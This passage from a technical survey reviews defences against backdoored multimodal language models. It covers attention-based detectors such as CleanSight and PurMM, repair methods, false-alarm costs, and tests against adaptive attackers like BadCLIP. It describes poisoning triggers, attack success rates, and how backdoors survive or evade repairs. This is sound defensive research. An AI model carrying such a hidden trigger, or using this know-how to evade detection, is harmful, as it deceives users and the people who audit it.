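Average scores can hide these errors. The spatial transformation lowered the BadNet model's CIDEr on COCO only from 135.70 to 130.57, even though it mirrored the pictures and rotated many of them heavily. Short captions usually name the main objects and rarely say which side they are on. If 5% of the questions in a visual question-answering test were about text, and accuracy on those questions fell from 65% to 5%, the overall score would drop by only three points. ZIP lowered the VQAv2 scores of most of the LLaVA models by about that much. A defender whose users rely on signs,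 colours or positions therefore needs to test questions about them separately.

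## Detecting and suppressing suspicious image tokens inside the model

A defender who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the image unaltered and, once the model has converted it into visual tokens, hide the suspicious ones from the layers that generate the answer. This avoids the errors that pixel-level purifiers introduce, and it has worked much better on generative models.

### How attention connects the picture and the question

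LLaVA's language model receives one sequence, made up of system tokens (fixed instructions), 576 visual tokens and the prompt tokens of the user's question. Each layer updates every token with information from itself and the tokens before it. Attention weights set how much comes from each. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

$$\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

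Here *q*<sub>i</sub> and *k*<sub>j</sub> are vectors that the layer computes from the two tokens, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the number of entries in each. Each layer computes several such sets of weights in parallel, one per head. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

In each attention head, a token's attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one part of the sequence means less for the rest. The last token's weights matter most for the answer because the model predicts the next word from that token.

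Visual tokens normally receive much less attention than text tokens in the middle layers, where most of the exchange between picture and text happens. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers reverse this pattern, sharply raising the share of attention that goes to the picture and lowering the share that goes to the prompt. They call this effect attention stealing. With a patch trigger, the tokens covering the patch had the highest attention weights. Triggers that cover the whole picture also produced peaks at particular spots, although the Blended trigger spread attention over more tokens.

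### Whether the abnormal attention causes the attack

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention stealing, the high attention on the trigger, causes the target output and is not just a side effect of the backdoor. The earlier finding that evenly spread attention stops the attack supports this. When they suppressed only the tokens with the highest weights, the attack also stopped, and the model could still interpret the picture.

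Averaging the visual weights stopped the attack, even though it left their total unchanged and so didn't directly return any attention to the prompt. The attack therefore seems to depend more on concentrating attention on the trigger than on taking it away from the prompt. Neither experiment shows that the attack needs to do both.

Another experiment used the logit lens to find when the target output takes over. This technique converts a layer's internal vector into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. On clean pictures, the correct answer "Yes" gained probability steadily from layer 11 onwards. On triggered pictures, "You", the first word of the target phrase, overtook "Yes" only in layers 24 to 32. A defence that acts soon after the middle layers is therefore early enough to prevent the switch.

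### How CleanSight works

CleanSight checks whether an input looks poisoned and suppresses tokens only if it does. The defender prepares it with about 200 clean image-question pairs. Each query then goes through these steps.

1. For every head in a few middle layers, CleanSight divides the last token's total attention to the picture by its total attention to the prompt.
2. It compares these ratios with their usual values on the clean samples and combines the differences into one score.
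3. If the score is below a threshold, the model answers as usual.
4. If the score is above the threshold, CleanSight lists every visual token that received more than a small amount of attention from any head in the last of those layers.
5. It hides the listed tokens in all later layers and for the rest of the answer.

For head *h* in layer ℓ, with *q* as the last token, the ratio is

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{picture}}\alpha_{q,j}^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\alpha_{q,j}^{\ell,h}}$$

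On LLaVA-1.5 7B, CleanSight monitors layers 10 to 12, which gives 96 ratios. Writing *s*<sub>i</sub> for each ratio, and μ<sub>i</sub> and σ<sub>i</sub> for its mean and standard deviation on the clean samples, the score is

$$d(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{96}\left(\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Each squared term averages about 1 on clean pictures, so a typical clean score is around √96, or 9.8. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the clean scores. They kept the heads separate because per-head ratios distinguished clean from triggered inputs more reliably than an average over heads.

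CleanSight hides a token by adding a large negative number to its attention score before the model converts the scores into weights. The token's weight falls almost to zero, and the other tokens' weights rise to make up the difference.

A defender with a different model has to find the right layers first. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocking attention between picture and text in one layer at a time and measuring how much the answers worsen. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the picture starts to influence the text noticeably at about layer 10, and the two interact most strongly in layers 12 to 14.

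#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose CleanSight monitors one layer with two heads, and the picture has four visual tokens. On clean samples, head A's ratio averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and head B's averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The score threshold is 3.

| | Clean picture, head A | Clean picture, head B | Triggered picture, head A | Triggered picture, head B |
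|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to each visual token | 0.05, 0.06, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.52, 0.03 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.08, 0.09 |
| Total to the picture | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Total to the prompt | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | 0.55 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviations from the clean mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |

The clean picture's score is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, so the model answers normally. The triggered picture's score is √(25² + 0.5²) ≈ 25, well above the threshold.

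CleanSight then takes each visual token's highest weight across the two heads, which gives 0.09, 0.10, 0.52 and 0.09. With a cutoff of 0.20, it hides only the third token, even though head B's weights look normal, because a high weight in one head is enough.

Suppose a head in the next layer would give 0.50 of its attention to the third token, 0.10 to the other visual tokens, 0.25 to the prompt and 0.15 to the system tokens. If the third token is hidden, the other shares double to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30.

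### How well CleanSight works

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight on the same backdoored LLaVA-1.5 models on which most pixel-level methods had failed. The table gives the ASR after CleanSight and the largest drop in clean performance on each dataset. Without a defence, every ASR was above 92%.

| Dataset | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojVLM | VLOOD | Largest drop in clean performance |
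|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.14% | 0% | 68.36 → 65.46, TrojVLM |
| OKVQA (questions) | 0% | 2.73% | 0% | 0% | 4.74% | 0% | 66.54 → 53.26, VLOOD |
| COCO (captions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.39% | 0% | 0.39% | 135.70 → 133.28, BadNet |
| Flickr8k (captions) | 1.56% | 2.34% | 0% | 0% | 4.65% | 2.18% | 104.16 → 85.91, VLOOD |

No attack succeeded on more than 5% of images. If each test used 256 images, a measured success rate of 0% means the true rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

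Clean performance hardly changed on VQAv2 and COCO, but the VLOOD models lost 13 points on OKVQA and 18 on Flickr8k. False alarms could explain these losses. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detector on VQAv2 and suppressed tokens on every input, the clean V-score fell by 9 to 14 points. They report false-alarm rates only for VQAv2, where most were 1% to 5%, so it is unclear how often CleanSight flagged clean pictures on the other datasets.

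#### Other models

Zhang and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. CleanSight cut the ASR from 100% to 0% for BadNet, Blended and ISSBA at every size. In 11 of these 12 tests, the V-score changed by at most 1.4 points. The exception was ISSBA on the largest model, where the score fell from 85.3 to 82.7.

The ASR was also 0% for the same three attacks on LLaVA-1.5 13B, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. These models connect the image encoder to the language model in different ways, so the abnormal attention is not specific to LLaVA's adapter. CleanSight did slightly worse when the LLaVA backdoor was in LoRA weights, with an ASR of 5.08% for BadNet and 3.02% for ISSBA. These additional tests left out TrojVLM and VLOOD, so they covered only attacks in which the target phrase replaces the whole answer.

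#### Lower poisoning rates

The default poisoning rate of 50% might make the abnormal attention unusually easy to detect, so Zhang and colleagues repeated three attacks at lower rates on VQAv2. The table gives the ASR before and after CleanSight.

| Poisoning rate | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
| 10% | 98.8% → 0% | 92.6% → 0% | 37.1% → 0.03% |
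| 1% | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 2.7% | 57.0% → 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detector still caught at least 97% of triggered inputs when only 30 of 3,000 examples were poisoned. The backdoor did not form when only three were poisoned. The reported attack success rate of 0.03% may be a misprint, because a single success would produce a rate that low only in a test of more than 3,000 images.

The results suggest that CleanSight doesn't need heavy poisoning to work against these attacks. They don't show whether it would detect TrojVLM, or any backdoor in a captioning model, at a lower poisoning rate.

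### How selective the suppression needs to be

CleanSight's defense depends on which visual tokens it removes, not only on how many. When Zhang and colleagues kept the detector but removed a random 90% of the visual tokens instead of those with high attention, the ASR was still 100% for BadNet and Blended and 98.83% for ISSBA.

The BadNet result also suggests that the trigger's information spreads beyond the patch. Suppose the patch covers nine visual tokens. Removing 90% of tokens at random would remove all nine in about 39% of pictures (0.9<sup>9</sup>). If only those nine tokens carried the trigger, the attack should have failed on those pictures, but it worked on every one. The image encoder probably mixes information between parts of the picture, so other tokens also carry traces of the trigger.

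However, CleanSight's default suppression may remove more than 90% of the tokens. Its cutoff is an attention weight of 0.0001. If a head spreads 10% of its attention evenly over the picture's 576 tokens, each receives about 0.00017, which is above the cutoff. One such head would be enough to hide the entire picture from the later layers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens CleanSight hides. A fairer control would remove the same number at random.

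They also tested a cutoff ten times higher, 0.001, assuming a detector that makes no mistakes. The ASR was still close to zero, and the model answered questions about triggered pictures almost as well as questions about clean ones, so hiding nearly all the image tokens is unnecessary. They attribute the good answers to earlier layers having already combined the picture's content with the text. Masking tests by Wan and colleagues suggest that diffusion language models similarly depend on a small set of image tokens.

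### How PurMM differs from CleanSight

In *PurMM*, an AAAI paper, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) present a defence that needs no clean samples. They found that when a backdoored model processes a triggered image, its attention looks normal in the early layers but concentrates on the trigger in the deeper ones. PurMM uses this pattern to find the trigger.

1. The model processes the picture and question, and PurMM averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer.
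2. For each visual token, it calculates the average attention that the token receives from itself and all later tokens.
3. In each layer, a clustering algorithm groups the visual tokens by this average, and PurMM marks the group with the highest attention.
4. It combines the marked tokens from all layers into one list of suspects.
5. It keeps a suspect only if a layer in the second half of the model marked that token or one of its eight neighbours in the picture.
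6. It replaces the vectors of the remaining suspects with zeros, and the model answers the question again.

For visual token *j* in a sequence of *T* tokens, the average in step 2 is

$$v_j^{\ell}=\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}\bar A_{i,j}^{\ell}$$

where Ā is the attention after averaging over heads. Step 5 matters because the early layers mark many tokens that have nothing to do with the trigger. Without this filter, the caption score on triggered Flickr30k pictures was 47.53 instead of 65.37.

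Clustering always produces a group with the highest attention, so PurMM removes tokens from clean pictures too. CleanSight avoids this by checking each input first, but it needs clean samples to set its threshold.

| | CleanSight | PurMM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean samples | About 200 | None |
| Pictures affected | Only those it flags | All |
| Triggers in its own tests | Patches and whole-picture triggers | Small local triggers |
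| Point of intervention | Attention after the monitored layers | Visual tokens before the language model |
| Location of the backdoor | Mostly the adapter | LoRA weights |

Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM on LLaVA-1.5 7B and InternVL2.5 8B. They put a black square in the centre of 10% of the training pictures and taught the models to refuse to answer when the square appeared. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and clean performance before and after PurMM.

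| Dataset | LLaVA, ASR | LLaVA, clean performance | InternVL, ASR | InternVL, clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 99.55% → 0.84% | 87.26 → 84.63 | 97.47% → 8.53% | 97.92 → 90.33 |
| IconQA | 84.40% → 4.04% | 82.30 → 80.07 | 93.07% → 31.52% | 97.21 → 93.94 |
| Flickr30k | 83.00% → 5.40% | 71.23 → 66.22 | 85.50% → 27.30% | 47.84 → 46.19 |

On LLaVA, PurMM also raised accuracy on triggered ScienceQA questions from 0.35% to 83.94%, almost the same as on clean ones. The ASR stayed below 3% whether 5%, 10% or 15% of the data was poisoned. A logo trigger was harder to remove than the black square, leaving an ASR of 5.80%.

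PurMM was much less effective on InternVL, where the attack still worked on more than a quarter of pictures in two of the three datasets. On InternVL captions, the pixel-level method DiffPure had an ASR of 22.40%, lower than PurMM's, although it damaged the captions far more. This result contradicts Jiang and colleagues' own statement that PurMM had the lowest ASR in every setting.

A more basic limitation is that PurMM relies on the trigger being small. A pattern spread over the whole picture might not produce one compact group of tokens to remove, and the tests did not include Blended, WaNet or ISSBA. The two methods' tests used different triggers, datasets and target phrases, so the results don't show which method works better.

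### The conflicting results on TrojVLM

Yang and colleagues compared CleanSight and PurMM on the same backdoored LLaVA-1.5 7B models and the same 512 COCO images. Both methods reduced BadNet's ASR to 0%. TrojVLM, which inserts the target phrase into an otherwise normal caption, had an ASR of 11.7% with CleanSight and 50.0% with PurMM.

The CleanSight ASR of 11.7% conflicts with the 0% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same attack, model and dataset under similar but not identical settings. It corresponds to 60 successes in 512 tests, far too many for chance to explain the difference.

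| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 50% | 10% |
| Place of the target phrase | Within the original caption | Random position in the original caption |
| Monitored layers | 10, 11 and 12 | 9, 10 and 11 |
| Clean calibration samples | 200 | 200 |
| Detection threshold | 99th percentile | 99th percentile |
| Suppression cutoff | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
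| Test pictures | Probably 256 | 512 |
| ASR after CleanSight | 0% | 11.7% |

The layer numbers probably refer to the same layers, because code usually counts from zero. A faulty installation also seems unlikely, because Yang and colleagues ran the official CleanSight code with its default settings, it worked against BadNet, and three of them had helped develop CleanSight.

The lower poisoning rate may have weakened the attention signal. CleanSight detected three other attacks at 10% and even 1%, so a low rate does not generally prevent detection. But those tests did not include TrojVLM, whose training also preserves the meaning of the caption. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this extra training makes the shift in attention milder, which would leave a smaller margin for detection when the poisoning rate falls.

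Yang and colleagues instead say that the random position of the phrase makes the abnormal attention harder to detect. This may be partly because CleanSight appears to check each input only once, before the model starts its answer. If the phrase comes halfway through a caption, the model's attention may not concentrate on the trigger until after this check. Comparing the position of the phrase in the 60 successful attacks with its position before the defence would test this.

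PurMM's 50.0% does not contradict its published results, because Jiang and colleagues tested only attacks that replace the whole answer. BadNet and TrojVLM both use a visible patch, so the difference between 0% and 50.0% probably comes from how the model learned to respond to the patch rather than how conspicuous the patch is.

Neither group varied the poisoning rate and the position of the phrase separately, so the cause of the conflict is unknown. For a defender, 11.7% is the safer estimate because it comes from a larger test and a less extreme poisoning rate. In the earlier results, TrojVLM also had the highest ASR of the six attacks after CleanSight on VQAv2, OKVQA and Flickr8k, which may indicate a weakness.

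## Setting the strength of a defence and measuring its cost

Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as PAR's distance threshold or the score at which CleanSight flags an input. A defender who doesn't have the trigger must choose this setting from clean performance alone, which shows part of the harm a stronger setting does but almost nothing about how much better it protects against the backdoor.

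### Choosing a setting without the trigger

A defender can decide how much clean performance to give up and then use the strongest setting within that limit, but this works only if a stronger setting lowers the ASR. When Singh and colleagues raised the weight of CleanCLIP's added loss from 1 to as much as 1,000 on a ResNet-50 CLIP model with the striped-patch backdoor, accuracy fell but the ASR stayed roughly constant. A defender who saw only the falling accuracy might have assumed that the backdoor was weakening too.

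Raising PAR's threshold on the same ResNet-50 model lowered the ASR with a small loss of accuracy, and the highest settings removed the backdoor completely. The results on ViT-B/32 were more mixed. The table's COCO columns show top-five caption retrieval.

| Trigger | Setting | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR | COCO clean score | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | CleanCLIP | 54.7% | 86.8% | 70.5% | 84.7% |
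| Striped patch | PAR, 2.15 | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| Striped patch | PAR, 2.25 | 53.4% | 44.2% | 68.6% | 48.8% |
| Striped patch | PAR, 2.3 | 52.3% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 42.3% |
| Triangle overlay | CleanCLIP | 54.6% | 91.4% | 70.2% | 98.5% |
| Triangle overlay | PAR, 2.15 | 54.9% | 15.6% | 70.2% | 91.5% |
| Triangle overlay | PAR, 2.25 | 54.4% | 14.7% | 68.3% | 94.0% |
| Triangle overlay | PAR, 2.3 | 53.8% | 12.1% | 67.6% | 89.2% |

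For the striped patch, raising the threshold from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points and the ASR by 9.5 points. For the triangles, the same change lowered the caption retrieval score by 2.6 points and left the ASR on that task at about 90%. Whether a higher threshold helps therefore depends on the trigger and the task.

Singh and colleagues chose PAR's default of 2.15 to make the comparison with CleanCLIP fair, not as a safety limit. They set it on the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch so that the two methods would have about the same accuracy, then used it for the other CLIP attacks, whatever the trigger.

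A defender can use the same idea more systematically by planting backdoors of their own:

1. Take a clean public model with the suspect model's architecture, and plant a different backdoor in each of several copies. Include patches, whole-picture triggers and more than one target.
2. Repair every copy at several strengths, and measure clean performance and ASR on each task that matters.
3. Rule out the settings that cost too much clean performance. From the rest, pick the one whose worst ASR is lowest.
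4. Apply that setting to the suspect model, and check that its clean performance changes about as much as it did on the copies.

The real trigger may still be harder to remove than any of the planted ones. A higher poisoning rate can also make a backdoor harder to remove. With the striped patch on ResNet-50, the ASR after PAR was 19% when the attacker had poisoned 0.25% of the pairs and 42.4% when the rate was 0.5%. A defender who plants only weak backdoors could therefore choose too gentle a setting.

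Step 3 uses the worst ASR because a combined score can hide a serious failure. Jiang and colleagues summarise each defence with the formula

$$\text{trade-off score}=\frac{\text{clean performance}+(100-\text{ASR})}{2}$$

With PurMM, InternVL had a clean performance of 93.94 and an ASR of 31.52% on the IconQA puzzles, for a trade-off score of 81.2. A model with a clean performance of 62.4 and an ASR of 0% would have the same score, though few defenders would consider the two equally safe.

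#### When the clean score points the wrong way

OrthoPurify's most important setting is the number of leading directions it compares. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with ten and using fewer if clean performance drops noticeably. They warn that using fewer directions may leave some of the backdoor in place. With three directions, several attacks still had a high ASR.

Choosing a setting by its clean score could lead a defender from a safe setting to an unsafe one. A drop in that score may have a cause other than the number of directions, such as clean samples that don't match the model's task, so it makes sense to try better samples before reducing the number.

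The method's other settings matter less against ordinary attacks. In tests with four attacks on LLaVA captions, any angle threshold between 30° and 70° gave an ASR of 0%, and CIDEr varied by less than two points. Eight clean samples were enough to remove the backdoor.

### Repairing with generated image-text pairs

The choice of clean data can affect the result more than the threshold does. Singh and colleagues kept the threshold at 2.15 and repeated the PAR repair on ViT-B/32 with pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset whose images come from a text-to-image model.

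| Trigger | Clean pairs | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR | COCO clean score | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 22.6% |
| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0% | 3.7% | 69.4% | 8.8% |
| Text overlay | 250,000 real | 56.1% | 37.3% | 70.2% | 45.4% |
| Text overlay | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5% | 5.9% | 70.2% | 15.1% |
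| Text overlay | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3% | 5.2% | 70.2% | 11.0% |

The synthetic pairs removed much more of the backdoor but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4 to 7 points. Singh and colleagues attribute this loss to the difference between generated and real data and to the learning schedule. The difference in data may also explain the lower ASR, since training on unfamiliar data probably changes the weights more.

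The runs with real data ended at a higher accuracy, so these results don't show that synthetic data gives a better trade-off. On ResNet-50, where Singh and colleagues varied the threshold for both kinds of data, the trade-off was similar, with slightly lower accuracy for the synthetic pairs. The runs with 500,000 pairs also trained for longer, and no run used 500,000 real pairs for comparison.

The effect on clean performance is very different in caption retrieval. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, the striped patch's ASR on COCO fell from 53.5% to 8.8%, and the clean score was almost the same as with real pairs. Singh and colleagues suggest that SynthCLIP's better captions may have helped. There is good reason to choose the synthetic data if the model is used only to match pictures with captions, but the decision is harder if it is used as a classifier.

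### What clean scores can hide

Two repairs can give a model almost the same clean accuracy but very different attack success rates. When Singh and colleagues used CleanCLIP on the striped patch, doubling the epochs from five to ten gave 49.7% accuracy and a 33.0% attack success rate, while raising the learning rate gave 49.8% and 16.8%.

A large loss of accuracy doesn't show that a repair worked. PAR removed much less of the backdoor triggered by the striped patch with 50,000 real pairs than with 250,000, yet accuracy was lower, at 48.4% instead of 53.0%.

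A rising score can also mislead. Clean fine-tuning raised LLaVA's CIDEr scores even where the backdoor survived almost intact. The training and test captions both came from COCO, so the model may have learned COCO's style better. Yang and colleagues tested their captioning models only on captioning, so they would not have detected a loss of other abilities, such as reading signs or answering questions.

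The same effect appears when OrthoPurify uses different clean samples. Yang and colleagues kept the COCO pictures but shortened the captions from an average of 10.3 words to 4.3. The ASR was still 0%, but the BadNet model's CIDEr after the repair was 112.03, compared with 125.85 with the original captions.

For TrojVLM, nearly all of the improvement depended on the choice of clean samples. OrthoPurify raised CIDEr by about 22 points with COCO samples but only about one point with samples from the question-answering task. Published clean scores therefore partly reflect how well the researchers' clean data matched their test data, and a defender with less suitable data can expect a lower score.

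### Tests to run before and after a repair

Some tests need the suspect model, while others need a model whose history the defender knows. A reasonable set would include the following:

- **Clean performance on the main task and at least one other.** For a CLIP-type model, this could mean both classification and caption retrieval. For a generative model, it could mean captions and questions, with separate scores for text, colours and positions if users rely on them.
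- **Repeated phrases on clean inputs.** The defender doesn't know the target output but can search for any phrase that appears in answers about unrelated pictures. Wan and colleagues measure target outputs on untriggered inputs as well as on triggered ones.
- **A sample of full answers.** Reading them can reveal a change in length or format that has altered the score without making the answers better or worse.
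- **ASR and answer quality on models with planted backdoors.** These tests use the same settings as the repair of the suspect model.
- **Clean performance on a benign model.** This should be a model of the same architecture, fine-tuned for the same task without poisoned data.
- **Repeated repairs with different random seeds.** A single run may be unusually good or bad.

Applying the defence to a benign model shows how much the defence itself reduces performance. On a backdoored model, the measured change also includes any recovery from damage the attack did. The table gives published results for two methods.

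| Defence | Benign model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | ResNet-50 CLIP, ImageNet accuracy | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| PAR | ResNet-50 CLIP, COCO retrieval | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| OrthoPurify | LLaVA captions, CIDEr | 125.23 | 133.07 |
| OrthoPurify | LLaVA questions, V-score | 71.03 | 66.93 |
| OrthoPurify | Qwen3-VL captions, CIDEr | 67.61 | 70.07 |
| OrthoPurify | Qwen3-VL questions, V-score | 84.24 | 85.87 |

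A clean LLaVA model lost 4.1 points on visual questions after treatment, although Yang and colleagues call the harm to clean models negligible. Part of that loss could be due to chance if the test used about 500 questions, as their main tests did. A defender who plans to treat every incoming model as a precaution should repeat the test with more questions.

OrthoPurify raised the benign LLaVA model's CIDEr captioning score by almost 8 points, although that model had no backdoor to remove. A similar rise in a backdoored model therefore doesn't show that the repair undid the attacker's damage. It is fairer to compare the repaired models with the benign model after the same treatment, which scored 133.07. All six repaired LLaVA models scored lower.

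OrthoPurify also flagged some directions in every benign model. Flagged directions are therefore not evidence that a model contains a backdoor.

### What false alarms cost

A defence that checks each input has a different kind of cost, because it harms only the clean inputs that it flags by mistake. If *f* is the false-positive rate and *c* is the average loss on a wrongly flagged input, the average loss over all clean inputs is

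$$\text{average loss}=f\times c$$

If CleanSight had a false-positive rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag 200 of 10,000 clean requests. When Zhang and colleagues applied the token suppression to every input, the BadNet model's V-score fell from 62.63 to 52.47, a loss of about 10 points. At a 2% false-positive rate, the average loss would be 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. In tests with backdoors designed to evade CleanSight, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 8%. At 8%, CleanSight would wrongly flag 800 requests, and the average loss would be 0.8 points.

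An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss a loss of 0.2 points, because one wrong answer in a test of 256 questions lowers the score by about 0.4 points. A defender should therefore count false alarms directly and check which inputs cause them. An average hides repeated failures on one kind of picture, such as scanned documents, where the loss could be greater than 10 points.

The formula also gives reason to doubt that a few false alarms caused the VLOOD model's 13-point loss on OKVQA. On VQAv2, even suppressing tokens on every input lowered the score by at most 14.5 points. If the average loss per flagged input was similar on OKVQA, CleanSight must have flagged more than 90% of the clean questions. Otherwise, each false alarm did much more damage on OKVQA, or something else lowered the score.

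#### Setting the alarm threshold

CleanSight's default threshold is the 99th percentile of 200 clean scores, so the expected false-positive rate is about 1%. Because only the two or three highest scores determine the threshold, the true rate could easily be a fraction of 1%, or 3%, depending on which samples happened to be chosen. It could be higher still if users' pictures differ from the samples.

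With only ten clean samples, the threshold would lie close to the highest of their scores. A new clean input has a one in eleven chance of exceeding that highest score, so the false-alarm rate would be about 9%. Zhang and colleagues found that about ten samples could keep the rate below roughly 20%. In their tests on BadNet and Blended, raising the threshold reduced false alarms while the detector still caught nearly every triggered input, so a defender worried about those attacks could set a high threshold. TrojVLM may require a lower one because it changes attention less.

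The best threshold also depends on the strength of the suppression. With a higher suppression cutoff, CleanSight would hide fewer tokens, so each false alarm would probably do less harm. A defender could then accept more false alarms to catch subtler triggers.

#### What to do with a flagged request

Even a good detector's alarms may be mostly false. Suppose that 10 triggered requests arrive with the 10,000 clean ones, and that CleanSight catches them all. It then flags 210 requests, of which only 10 are attacks. An operator who treated every flagged user as an attacker would be wrong about 20 times for each time they were right.

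Refusing to answer flagged requests would also lower the V-score much more than hiding tokens does. On each false alarm, the BadNet model would lose its full score of about 63 points instead of 10. At a 2% false-positive rate, this would raise the average loss from 0.2 to about 1.3 points.

### Clean samples, repair time and delay

Yang and colleagues measured repair times and the delay per query on LLaVA-1.5 7B with COCO captions. The table gives their results, with the delay calculated as the increase over the 1.47 seconds an undefended query takes.

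| Defence | Clean samples | Repair time | Added delay per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 1,000 | 1,521 seconds, two GPUs | None |
| Fine-Pruning | 1,000 | 1,766 seconds, two GPUs | None |
| ANP | 500 | 9,367 seconds, two GPUs | None |
| CLP | None | No GPU time | None |
| OrthoPurify | 64 | 46 seconds, one GPU | None |
| CleanSight | 200 | None | 0.73 seconds |
| PurMM | None | None | 3.22 seconds |

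OrthoPurify was about 33 times faster than clean fine-tuning and used one GPU instead of two. Much of the speedup comes from processing fewer examples. OrthoPurify processed 128 in its eight steps, while clean fine-tuning processed 2,000 in two passes over 1,000 examples.

PurMM is slower than CleanSight partly because it makes the model answer each question a second time.

A repair that takes *C* seconds saves time overall once the number of queries exceeds

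$$n=\frac{C}{t_{\text{defended}}-t_{\text{undefended}}}$$

Yang and colleagues rounded OrthoPurify's repair time to 50 seconds. PurMM adds 3.223 seconds per query and CleanSight adds 0.733, so their added processing time reaches 50 seconds after about 16 and 68 queries, respectively. Over 10,000 queries, PurMM would add about nine hours and CleanSight about two.

These break-even points count only computing time and leave out the work of collecting trusted samples and the time needed to test the result. Captioning 512 test pictures takes about 12.5 minutes at the undefended speed, far longer than the 46-second OrthoPurify repair. The inference-time defences need testing too, so including test time doesn't necessarily favour them.

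CLIP repairs need far more data. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 image-text pairs in their main tests. CleanCLIP and PAR need the same computation per pair, but PAR ran for ten epochs and CleanCLIP for five, so PAR used about twice as much computation in total.

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trap on Text, a detector that needs no clean reference data and no knowledge of the model's parameters or architecture. It changes the meaning of the user's prompt in controlled ways, then checks how consistent the model's responses are and how much its confidence shifts. The model has to answer at least one altered prompt for every query the detector checks, so the computation per query should roughly double or more.

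## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Nearly all the results so far come from tests against attackers who did not account for the defence. A real attacker can do better, because the code for PAR, CleanSight and OrthoPurify is public. An adaptive attacker can run the defence on their own copy of the poisoned model and change the trigger or the training before releasing it.

### What the attacker knows and controls

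An attacker who adds a few poisoned pictures to a web dataset can do much less than a company that fine-tunes the whole model for a customer. The result of an adaptive test therefore means little unless it is reported with what the attacker knew and could change. The table gives these details for the main published tests.

| Test | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
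| BadCLIP against CLIP repairs | The weights of the model they will poison | The trigger and the poisoned training |
| Adaptive tests of InverTune | Those weights and every detail of the defence | The trigger and the poisoned fine-tuning data |
| Adaptive tests of CleanSight | How it detects inputs and suppresses tokens | The whole fine-tuning run, but only the adapter's weights |
| Adaptive tests of OrthoPurify | How it compares weight changes | The whole fine-tuning run, but only the adapter's weights |
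| Re-poisoning | The original trigger | New training data after the repair |
| Reactivation | The repaired weights, their outputs or neither | Only the images sent to the repaired model |

In a survival test, researchers plant a backdoor, apply the defence and check whether the trigger still works. In an evasion test, the attacker tries to make whatever the defence inspects, such as attention or weight changes, look normal. A restoration test measures how easily the attacker can bring the backdoor back after a successful repair. A defence can do well in one of these tests and badly in another.

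### BadCLIP and knowledge of the model

BadCLIP (Liang et al., CVPR 2024) uses knowledge of the victim model. The attacker optimises a 16 × 16 patch on the CLIP model they plan to poison, then trains the model while keeping its weights close to their original values. The poisoned model already fits clean data well, so fine-tuning on clean data changes the weights only slightly, which may help the backdoor survive.

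Singh and colleagues repaired the ResNet-50 model that BadCLIP's developers released. The last column of the table shows how often the model ranked a correct caption first for a triggered COCO photograph.

| Treatment | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR | COCO ASR | Correct caption despite trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| CleanCLIP | 53.8% | 40.1% | 62.6% | 16.3% |
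| PAR | 53.4% | 30.4% | 31.2% | 23.2% |

After PAR, the model chose a correct caption for 45.3% of clean photographs, about twice the rate for triggered ones. The patch therefore still caused errors on many photographs where the target caption did not appear.

These figures show how well PAR works against an attacker who knew the model but not the defence, since BadCLIP appeared before PAR. The striped patch, which requires no knowledge of the model, was more successful against PAR, with an ASR of 42.4%. A trigger that a particular defence handles badly can evidently be more effective than one designed with knowledge of the model.

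The lower rates on ViT-B/32 (19.6% after CleanCLIP and 18.2% after PAR) come from a weaker version of the attack. Singh and colleagues optimised a new patch with BadCLIP's code but poisoned the model with their own standard training instead of BadCLIP's. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues found ASRs above 75% after either repair on the same architecture.

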